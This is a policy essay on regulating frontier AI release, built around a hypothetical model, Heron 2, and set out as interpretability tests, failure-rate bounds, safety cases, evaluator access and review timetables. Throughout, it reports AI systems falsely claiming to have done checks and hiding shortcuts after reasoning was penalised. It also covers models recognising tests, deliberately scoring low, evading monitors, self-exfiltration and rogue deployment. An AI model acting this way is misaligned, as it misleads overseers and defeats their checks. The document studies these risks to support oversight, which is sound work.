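Calder fails because it was confident and wrong about biology. A real exam would need far more than two forecasts, since one badly wrong forecast can decide the result of a short exam.

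### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the translated activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

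This is a convincing account of the behaviour's origin, and it gives the developer something to fix. The interpretability tool may not have been needed to find it, though. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases, including this one, in which the tool had suggested a cause, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

In a follow-up comment, Hubinger proposed a stricter test, in which the developer must fix a failure solely by removing training data. A developer can often suppress a bad behaviour by adding examples of good behaviour, without learning where the bad behaviour came from. Removing the right data is much harder without knowing the cause.

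Another commenter objected that nobody can afford to retrain a model near the frontier just for a test, and Hubinger agreed that the literal version is too expensive. The cost depends on where in training the cause lies. Heron 2's later training took 0.9 × 10^25 of its 4.5 × 10^25 operations, so repeating it would take a fifth of the total computation. If the cause lay in the initial training, Calder would have to retrain from the beginning or test a smaller model, which might not behave the same way.

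Hubinger also suggested that, if AI advances slowly enough, developers might only have to explain failures after they happen. A company that had correctly explained all its past failures would have passed a demanding test. But this approach only works if early failures are small enough to recover from. Someone would also have to check the explanations, given that Anthropic revised its own account of its models' break-ins between July and September 2026.

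### Why a reliable bound is so hard to establish

A bound on the harm a model can do is closest to what the public wants from a regulator, but it is also the hardest to prove. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. He suggests roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

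Nanda once believed interpretability was the realistic route to such safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive model can easily give the right answers, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. He now thinks this argument applies a higher standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but to show that there is no deception, they would have to know they hadn't missed anything. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

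One reader replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts researchers had studied. Running only the understood part is an attractive idea, but current methods are far from making it possible.

Nanda still favours interpretability as one tool among several, because its errors may differ from those of other tests. A regulator can use it this way too, investigating worrying results without taking clean ones as proof of safety.

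Testers can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without examining its internals, but the bound is weak for rare failures. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be almost one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail nearly 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

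The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model treats both the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 sets of tests for internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In 10 sets, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The researchers warn that these percentages aren't precise, but any such recognition weakens a bound based on testing alone.

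A developer can more easily guarantee a limit on the model's surroundings. For example, a model with no network connection can't attack a website, whatever its internal workings. But the developer learns little about the model itself from this kind of limit, which lasts only as long as the barrier holds.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is a large exception to Hubinger's view that releasing powerful products without understanding them is far from normal in any other industry. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they cause unconsciousness. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still dispute how it works. US law requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective, but not to explain its mechanism.

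Clinical trials make it reasonable to approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown. A company tests the drug at set doses, for a named condition, on people who resemble its future patients. Randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison treatment lets the company separate the drug's effect from other causes. Companies also study how the body absorbs the drug and which doses are poisonous, so even a drug with an unknown mechanism is partly understood.

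General-purpose models don't meet several of the conditions that make drug trials work. Their users can ask for almost anything, and some look for ways to make them misbehave. Small changes can have large effects, as when two new names almost eliminated Gemma's mistake. A model may also recognise a test and act differently because of it, which a pill can't do. Every copy of a model has the same flaw, whereas a bad reaction to a drug usually harms one patient. Copies can also work together, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

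The comparison still works for some AI products. A hospital could run a proper trial of a model that only looks for fractures in X-rays, and would then have little reason to demand an explanation of how the model works. The case for requiring understanding is strongest when a model will be used in far more ways than a trial could sample. A law could therefore accept good trial results for a narrow use, but also require an understanding of the model before a general release.

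A regulator needs a good reason to expect a model to behave acceptably, and understanding the model can provide one. Such understanding is necessary for safety only when tests and barriers can't provide enough assurance, which is probably the case for the most capable general-purpose models.

### When a standard becomes a ban or paperwork

In April 2025 Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. But he opposed requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability methods at that stage, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred that companies disclose how they used these methods.

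He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), but he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, a law requiring reliable diagnosis before release would have delayed the release of such models by at least three years, unless the research went faster than he expected.

A loose rule fails in the opposite way. If a developer only has to describe its efforts to understand a model, it can submit a long document about its research and release the model whatever the research found. Each kind of understanding can go wrong in both directions:

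| Kind | Too strict | Too loose | A possible middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Explain every behaviour through the model's internal parts | List the interpretability methods used | Correctly predict 12 of 20 interventions on behaviours the regulator picks |
| Prediction | Foresee every test result | Publish forecasts with ranges of any width | Beat an outsider's total score over 100 sealed forecasts |
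| Bound | Prove that the model will never deceive anyone | Report that a search found nothing | Find 80% of the flaws that outsiders planted with at least three methods, and keep within the stated limit under attack |
| Origin | Trace every behaviour to its data | Give a plausible story | Remove each serious unexplained behaviour by changing its supposed cause |

The numbers in the last column are only illustrations, and a regulator should test them on existing models before making them binding. If every model passes, the standard probably adds only paperwork, and if none does, it is a ban on release for now. A legislature might want such a ban because it thinks developers should wait until models are better understood, but it should vote for the ban openly instead of leaving it to a technical rule.

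The middle versions don't need to apply equally to every model. Under Hubinger's idea of raising the requirement with capability, a weak model could pass on forecasts alone, while a model that was good at designing pathogens would also have to meet the bound and origin tests. The mechanism test could remain optional until the methods improve, and a developer that passed it could get credit towards the other tests.

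Suppose Calder now traces Heron 2's biology skill to a set of laboratory manuals in a later stage of its training. Calder repeats that stage without the manuals, and the score falls from 22% to 9%. Calder has passed the origin test for biology and can release the retrained version with a much smaller risk of misuse, as long as the other tests still come out well.

The false reports of completed checks are harder to resolve, because neither of Calder's explanations held up. Heron 2 would therefore fail the origin test if the regulator classed this behaviour as serious. The regulator could still allow its use for tasks where separate software confirms every check, because a false report would then do little harm. Calder would have to find the cause before the regulator could allow unsupervised work in a laboratory or a power station.

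## Using test results, safety cases and audits as evidence

Calder can't explain why Heron 2 sometimes reports checks it hasn't done, and regulators will often face developers in that position. Regulators can still examine the test results, the argument from those results that a particular use is safe, and outside auditors' findings on both.

### What the tests measure

A test of dangerous capability measures the best a model can do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network or plan the steps of making a pathogen, then compare its score with an expert's. They should switch off the filters, supply good tools and allow many attempts, because a weak set-up understates the model's ability. Researchers call this elicitation, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on it for hacking and for harmful manipulation. A success proves that the model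 has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

Tests of tendency measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. Testers might set a task that the model can't finish honestly, or leave a password somewhere it isn't allowed to look, and count how often it misbehaves. The count depends heavily on the situation, so a low rate of cheating on coding tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it handles payments.

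In red-teaming, experts try to provoke a failure, for example by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The regulator needs to know how long they tried and how skilled they were, because it is much easier for a filter to withstand two generalists for an afternoon than specialists for a month.

Hard tests are becoming expensive to build. Many frontier models now score highly on routine hacking tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so those scores are a poor guide to the limits of a model's abilities. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A regulator that wants dependable tests will probably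 have to pay for some of them itself and keep them secret.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How much a clean record proves

The rule that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n follows from a short calculation. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

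(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A few failures make the required number of trials much larger:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

Heron 2 falsely reported a check in 14 of 2,000 runs, or 0.7%. The same method gives an upper bound of about 1.1%.

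The trials have to be independent, and a developer can easily get this wrong. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts and runs each one 3,000 times. That makes three million trials, but if the model's failures depend on the prompt, the tester has sampled only 1,000 cases. The bound is then 0.3%, 3,000 times higher than one in a million.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. An attacker searches for the rare prompt that causes a failure and then reuses it, so a model that passed three million trials without a failure could still fail nearly every time for that attacker.

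Developers can show that a failure rate is very low with fewer trials by combining two measurements. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that a model attempts a forbidden action in fewer than one task in 1,000. Testers then plant 3,000 such attempts, and a monitor catches them all, which shows that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden action gets through less than once in a million tasks, and showing this took only 6,000 trials. (Confidence drops to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.) But independence is a doubtful assumption, since a capable model might misbehave mainly when the monitor can't see it. More trials of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the failures are independent, so the developer has to argue that they are.

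### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks this main claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists rebuttals, which are reasons a sub-claim might be false, and answers them. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

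A safety case lets a regulator examine one sub-claim at a time and see which sub-claims have no evidence. Such gaps are hard to spot in a long list of test scores.

The nearest published equivalents for frontier models are the risk reports that Anthropic began with a pilot in October 2025. The section on misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour.

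None of the four sub-claims is stronger than "unlikely", and two are worded only as "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are separate lines of evidence. The conclusion is too strong if one mistake, such as a general failure to notice well-hidden misbehaviour, could undermine all four. A reviewer should therefore ask what the sub-claims have in common, as well as whether each is true.

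Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. Its February report lists eight ways, including a model that poisons the training data of its successors and one that copies itself out of the company. No test can show that such a list is complete, so outsiders should be able to add to it.

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers use safety cases. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the final tests are only one step. AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe to release because nobody found a serious problem at the end. The result can be "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that gives evidence for its claim of no new cyberattack risk but doesn't argue that the evidence is enough.

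Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case makes people reason worse. Anyone who has to argue for a release will tend to look for evidence that supports it. A law could reduce this danger by having an outsider write rebuttals to the safety case, and by requiring the developer to start the case before training and keep it up to date.

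### Three arguments and the understanding they need

The easiest argument for release is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Google DeepMind researchers made this kind of argument about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives its developer in pursuit of its own aims. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, they tested whether Gemini models could work out their own circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails both tests very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its aims.

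Arguing that a model lacks a worrying ability takes little understanding of the model, but it does require tests that draw out what the model can do. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading AI conference, treats the absence of such an ability as a claim "under a stated evaluation regime". A registration filing should limit its claim in the same way and state which tools, how many attempts and how much time the testers allowed. If the model could score low on purpose, the argument becomes more complicated, because the developer also needs some reason to trust that it didn't.

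This evidence also goes out of date as models improve. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust, and predicted that this would change substantially within months.

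Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. To do this, the developer must understand in detail how the filters and monitors work and how well the model can get around them. The argument mostly fails for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

Tests of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests can't show whether the filter is switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor comparing the list of places where people use the model with the filters' logs might have found the gap in a day.

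The remaining argument is that the model is trustworthy and won't cause harm, even though it could get past the safeguards and do so. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic described a commitment to make an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals for future models above a certain level of capability. This argument requires the most understanding of the model, because good test results can't rule out deception. Interpretability results can support such a case, but they aren't yet enough to make it on their own.

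Most real safety cases mix the three. In February 2026, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that by August it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A regulator that sees a change like that should ask which sub-claim has weakened.

### Finding the weakest link

Suppose Calder wants to release Heron 2 for office tasks in which separate software confirms every check the model reports. Its safety case might look like this:

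| Part | Content | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Fewer than two tasks in 100,000 end with an undetected false report | The three sub-claims below | Customers' tasks may differ from the tests |
| Sub-claim A | Heron 2 makes a false report in at most 1.1% of tasks | 14 false reports in 2,000 runs | Longer tasks may give it more chances |
| Sub-claim B | The software misses at most 0.1% of false reports | It caught all 3,000 that testers planted | Real false reports may be harder to spot |
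| Sub-claim C | Every task passes through the software | A statement from Calder's engineers | Some customers may connect in another way |

If all three sub-claims hold, an undetected false report occurs in 1.1% × 0.1% of tasks, or about 1.1 in 100,000. But if 1% of tasks bypass the software, those tasks alone add 1% × 1.1%, or 11 in 100,000, and the top claim fails by a wide margin.

Sub-claim C is the weakest part of the safety case because it is the only sub-claim without a measurement behind it. Calder could run another 10,000 tests of the model and barely improve the case, but a week spent checking the connections might be enough to fix it. The regulator could also make release conditional on software that refuses any task it can't confirm.

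METR found a similar weakness in a real case. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, because the model couldn't replace even entry-level researchers at Anthropic. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to show whether this was true, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

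The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so one who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of those conversations.

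The reasoning also had a gap that a better survey wouldn't have closed. An AI model could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the questions and the model did everything else.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have had those months of use, and would have had good reason to send the filing back even though the conclusion was probably right. The regulator should ask for a better survey and more direct evidence instead of declaring the model dangerous.

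### When written reasoning stops being evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this as one safeguard among several. It warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected, and that developers' later choices could make the reasoning less informative.

In October 2026 Google described how this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and played no part in any released model.

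During the training run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

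A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead a regulator. Take 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and assume that their number grew by the same 26%:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |

A reviewer who only read the reasoning would have seen a 10% improvement while the behaviour got worse.

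A developer that relies on a model's written reasoning in its filing should state whether that reasoning was rewarded or penalised at any stage of training, and should let an evaluator check the training records. If it was, a lack of suspicious reasoning should count for very little. An admission of misconduct would still count, since there is no obvious reason why a model would produce a false one.

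Reasoning can also lose its value for reasons other than training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. The UK's AI Security Institute warned on 2 December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this warning on the institute's tests of models before release. Regulators that accept written reasoning as evidence should plan for a time when they can no longer do so.

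### What outside evaluators need

Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see all of the internals and train the model further, which can bring out abilities that questions alone would miss.

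One proposal sets three levels of access to a model and information about it. The lowest might suit a minor update, and the middle one a significant jump in ability. The highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a much larger jump, or any case where the decision to release depends on the test results. Taken literally, that last condition would require the highest level for every model that needs approval before release. Few regulators could arrange this at first, so it makes sense to start with the most dangerous models.

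Giving evaluators more access creates more opportunities for theft. An evaluator could also leak a secret or carry it to a rival without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises.

Evaluators are often shorter of time than of access. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, cites public records that show much shorter periods for several recent models. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. According to the list, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in 2026, and the UK institute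 had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Short testing periods limit how low a failure rate evaluators can demonstrate. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection with capped usage. If the cap allowed ten five-minute runs at a time, evaluators could complete 2,880 runs a day. Three days without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 2,900, and 20 days would put it below about one in 19,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take almost three years without a failure.

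Time also limits which questions an evaluator can try to answer. The evaluation company Apollo Research had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before release but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. A regulator should treat such a case as missing evidence, because a developer could easily write "Apollo Research tested the model" in a filing and let the reader assume that the model had passed.

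Independence is the hardest of the three to secure while companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he sees short windows and limited access as results of this. METR's own reports contain the evidence:

- For the review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto or redact anything.
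- In the study of four companies, none of them had a right to approve METR's public report, but each could leave silently until it had approved the use of its private information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend fully and mattered little to its conclusions.
- For the August report, Anthropic again had a veto and again didn't use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. They expect different terms in future.

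A veto can influence what a reviewer writes even if it is never used, and readers can't tell how much. METR deserves credit for publishing these terms, because the reviews would otherwise look more independent than they were.

A registration law could give evaluators a right to the access they need, forbid developers to veto their findings, and leave decisions about redacting dangerous details to the regulator. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act provides for, would help keep out incompetent firms, but a licensed firm that depends on the developer for its next contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The developer could therefore pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the evaluator.

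The law should require audits of records as well as tests of the model. An evaluator with white-box access could study Heron 2 for months without learning whether customers can bypass the checking software.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

A regulator should demand more evidence when a model could do more harm and when the safety argument relies more on the model's good behaviour. The scale proposed below starts from the EU's 20 business days, and a regulator would need to adjust the other periods after trying them.

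| Model and use | Main argument | Evidence from the developer | Outside check | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to a registered model | Nothing important has changed | The fixed tests, repeated on the new version | Black-box access for five business days | Very little |
| New model that scores far below every danger level | It lacks the ability | Capability tests with the filters off, and a search for deliberately low scores | Grey-box access for 20 business days | Enough to trust the elicitation |
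| Model with a dangerous ability, behind safeguards | The safeguards suffice | Red-teaming results, miss rates on planted attempts, and logs of where the safeguards run | Grey-box access for 20 business days, and an audit of the logs | A good knowledge of the safeguards and how the model might evade them |
| Model that could defeat its safeguards | It is trustworthy | All of the above, with the training history and tests of prediction, bounds and origin | White-box access for at least 60 business days, with only limited release until then | A great deal, probably more than any developer now has |

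## Reviewing a filing and limiting the power to refuse

On 1 April 2027, Calder Labs files for the public release of Heron 2, which it hopes to launch on 14 June. The regulator has to read the filing, test the model, raise its doubts with Calder and reach a decision it can defend. It will sometimes hold back a sound model or approve a bad one. In the United States, a refusal could violate the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure.

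### From receipt to decision

The timetable below is a proposal. It gives reviewers the EU's 20 business days and lets the developer answer before the regulator refuses anything.

| Date (2027) | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April | The filing arrives |
| 8 April | The completeness check ends |
| 9 April to 6 May | Reviewers test the model and send questions |
| 7 May | Calder receives the draft findings |
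| 21 May | Calder's reply is due |
| 1 June | The regulator decides and gives reasons |
| 8 June | Last day for an internal appeal |
| 22 June | The appeal panel decides |

In the first week, an official checks that every item is present and that the digital fingerprint matches the model Calder has supplied for testing. If anything is missing, the official sends Calder one list of all the missing items, and the review period starts when they arrive. Without the single-list rule, an understaffed office could keep delaying the review by finding a new gap every week.

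Reviewers then look for weaknesses in the safety case. They repeat a sample of Calder's tests without saying which ones, because a developer may report its experiments dishonestly. *Certified Safe* lists this among the problems of enforcing approval. On 23 April the reviewers ask how customers will connect to the model. Calder's engineers had said that every task passes through the checking software, but when the engineers look again, they find that 1% of tasks in their trials bypass it.

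In its draft findings, the regulator tells Calder what it intends to refuse and why. Calder has two weeks to correct mistakes or propose a narrower release. Calder offers to close the other route.

On 1 June the regulator registers Heron 2 for office tasks, on condition that the software rejects any task it can't confirm. The regulator refuses to register it for unsupervised laboratory work because Calder still can't explain the false reports. The decision gives the evidence for each finding and states what Calder would have to show to get the refusal lifted.

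Calder can appeal to a panel of people who took no part in the review. The panel considers only the evidence the reviewers had. New evidence goes back to the reviewers, so developers gain nothing by saving their best tests for the appeal. After the appeal, Calder can go to court.

*Certified Safe* reports that FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug, so two months is quick by comparison.

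### Staff, computing power and access

Suppose a review like this one needs ten people for eight weeks: specialists in biology and hacking, engineers to run the tests, someone to examine the safety case, a security auditor and a lawyer. Twenty filings a year would take 1,600 person-weeks, or about 36 people working 44 weeks each. But filings won't arrive evenly, and if six developers file in the same two months, the regulator will need 60 reviewers at once. It also needs people to build new tests, hear appeals and inspect models after release, so a staff of about 120 seems a reasonable minimum.

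The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. An agency of that size could probably handle 20 filings if it gave up much of its research. The American testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, 120 people would cost $30 million a year, not counting the cost of tests.

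Computing power is a smaller problem. Heron 2 uses 200 billion parameters for each token, so generating one token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. If the tests produce 10 billion tokens, they need about 4 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number Calder used for training.

Further training to bring out hidden abilities takes much more computation. At 1% of the original training compute, it would take 4.5 × 10^23 operations, or 13 days on a thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A regulator could rent those chips, but doing the work on Calder's own machines makes more sense because the parameters would never leave the building.

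Government reviewers can buy chips more easily than they can get access to a model. The UK institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger staff wouldn't have given it more time. Government reviewers would need the same legal right of access as outside evaluators, and the review period should pause whenever the developer withholds access.

### Where AI is a poor fit for approval

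Even a well-staffed agency may be applying the wrong method. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell find four areas in which frontier AI is a poor fit for FDA-style approval. Each implies a condition for approval to work.

| Condition | How a drug meets it | Where AI falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | A fixed molecule at a stated dose | Models change often, and tools and safeguards change what they can do |
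| People know roughly which harms to expect | Trials count deaths and known side effects | Nobody can list all the harms or give them credible probabilities |
| Harm stays mostly with the user | A bad reaction usually injures the patient | One user's model can attack strangers, and copies can spread |
| One firm controls the product's path to the user | The manufacturer makes it and writes the label | One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds the app |

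A law can partly meet the first and last conditions. It can require registration of a model together with its tools and safeguards, as proposed earlier, and a new filing when someone else changes them. It can also limit a first release to customers who would bear most of the harm themselves, though that rules out the general release most developers want.

The second condition is the most serious. Reviewers can only test for harms they have thought of, and the refusal of laboratory work for Heron 2 is based on a behaviour that Calder happened to notice. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible, and they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help with some of these problems. That leaves open what to do if a dangerous model arrives before the tests improve.

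### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would move most of the technical work out of government. They proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and each sets its own tests and rules for reaching the outcome. Every developer must sign up with one of these regulators and stay in good standing. The government checks the regulators and can take away their licences.

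Hadfield compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The SEC has to approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield thinks competition is essential because nobody yet knows how to test AI well. Private regulators could raise money from investors, hire scarce experts and profit from inventing better methods.

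For Heron 2, Calder would choose a private regulator, pay it and meet its requirements. The government would never review the model itself, which would solve much of the staffing problem described above.

It would also let Calder choose its own examiner, which risks regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a private regulator could lose a quarter of its income if one client left.

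Hadfield accepts that private regulators can be captured but thinks the risk is probably no higher than with public ones, and perhaps lower. Public regulators are exposed to capture because politicians need campaign money, officials move to jobs in industry, and agencies are often short of expertise. A private regulator can win business by being cheap and easy to deal with, but it loses all its business if the government finds that it isn't achieving the required outcome. Rival regulators also have a reason to report one another.

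Judging private regulators by their results works best where failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars and see within a year or two which regulator is too lenient. It can't do that for biological attacks because they are too rare. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one would have more clients. The government would need another measure, such as how many deliberately planted flaws each regulator finds, and it would need its own experts to plant them.

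Taking away a private regulator's licence can also damage the market. When Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, after its conviction in the Enron scandal, only four large accounting firms remained. A government with two or three private AI regulators might hesitate to revoke the licence of one.

Payment rules could encourage private regulators to watch for unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of private regulators mathematically and favours "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards regulators by default but withholds the reward when it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. If it paid only for violations caught, a regulator whose clients behaved well would earn nothing for watching them.

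*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the board, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. A public agency should adopt the same rules, since it will recruit from the same companies.

Licensed private testers could help review filings while the government keeps the final decision. The agency would assign a tester to each filing, as suggested earlier, and secretly repeat some of the tester's work.

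### How often a review would be wrong

Reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose 20 developers file in a year and two of the models have a serious defect. Suppose also that the review catches 70% of defective models and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones.

- Rightly held: 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 models
- Wrongly held: 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 models
- Held in total: 4.1 models, of which about a third (34%) deserve it
- Released: 15.9 models, of which 0.6 (3.8%) are defective

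Without any review, 10% of released models would be defective. The review cuts that by more than half, yet two out of three developers whose models it holds have done nothing wrong. This happens because sound models are so much more common than defective ones. The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Defective models | Caught | Sound models flagged | Held | Share of holds that are right | Share of releases that are defective |
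|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 70% | 15% | 4.1 | 34% | 3.8% |
| 2 of 20 | 90% | 15% | 4.5 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 2 of 20 | 70% | 5% | 2.3 | 61% | 3.4% |
| 2 of 20 | 90% | 40% | 9.0 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 1 of 20 | 70% | 15% | 3.6 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 6 of 20 | 70% | 15% | 6.3 | 67% | 13.1% |

The fourth row shows the results for an agency that becomes stricter without getting better at testing. Compared with the agency in the first row, it catches 0.4 more defective models a year and wrongly holds 4.5 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a defective model does more than about 11 times as much damage as holding a sound one. It does for a model that might help start a pandemic, but not for one that gives bad tax advice.

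The review delays even developers who pass it. If it adds 30 days to every release and a hold adds another 90, the 18 sound models lose a total of 540 days to routine review, and the 2.7 wrongly held ones lose another 243. Routine review therefore causes more than two-thirds of the delay. An agency that wants to reduce this delay should probably start by making its routine reviews faster.

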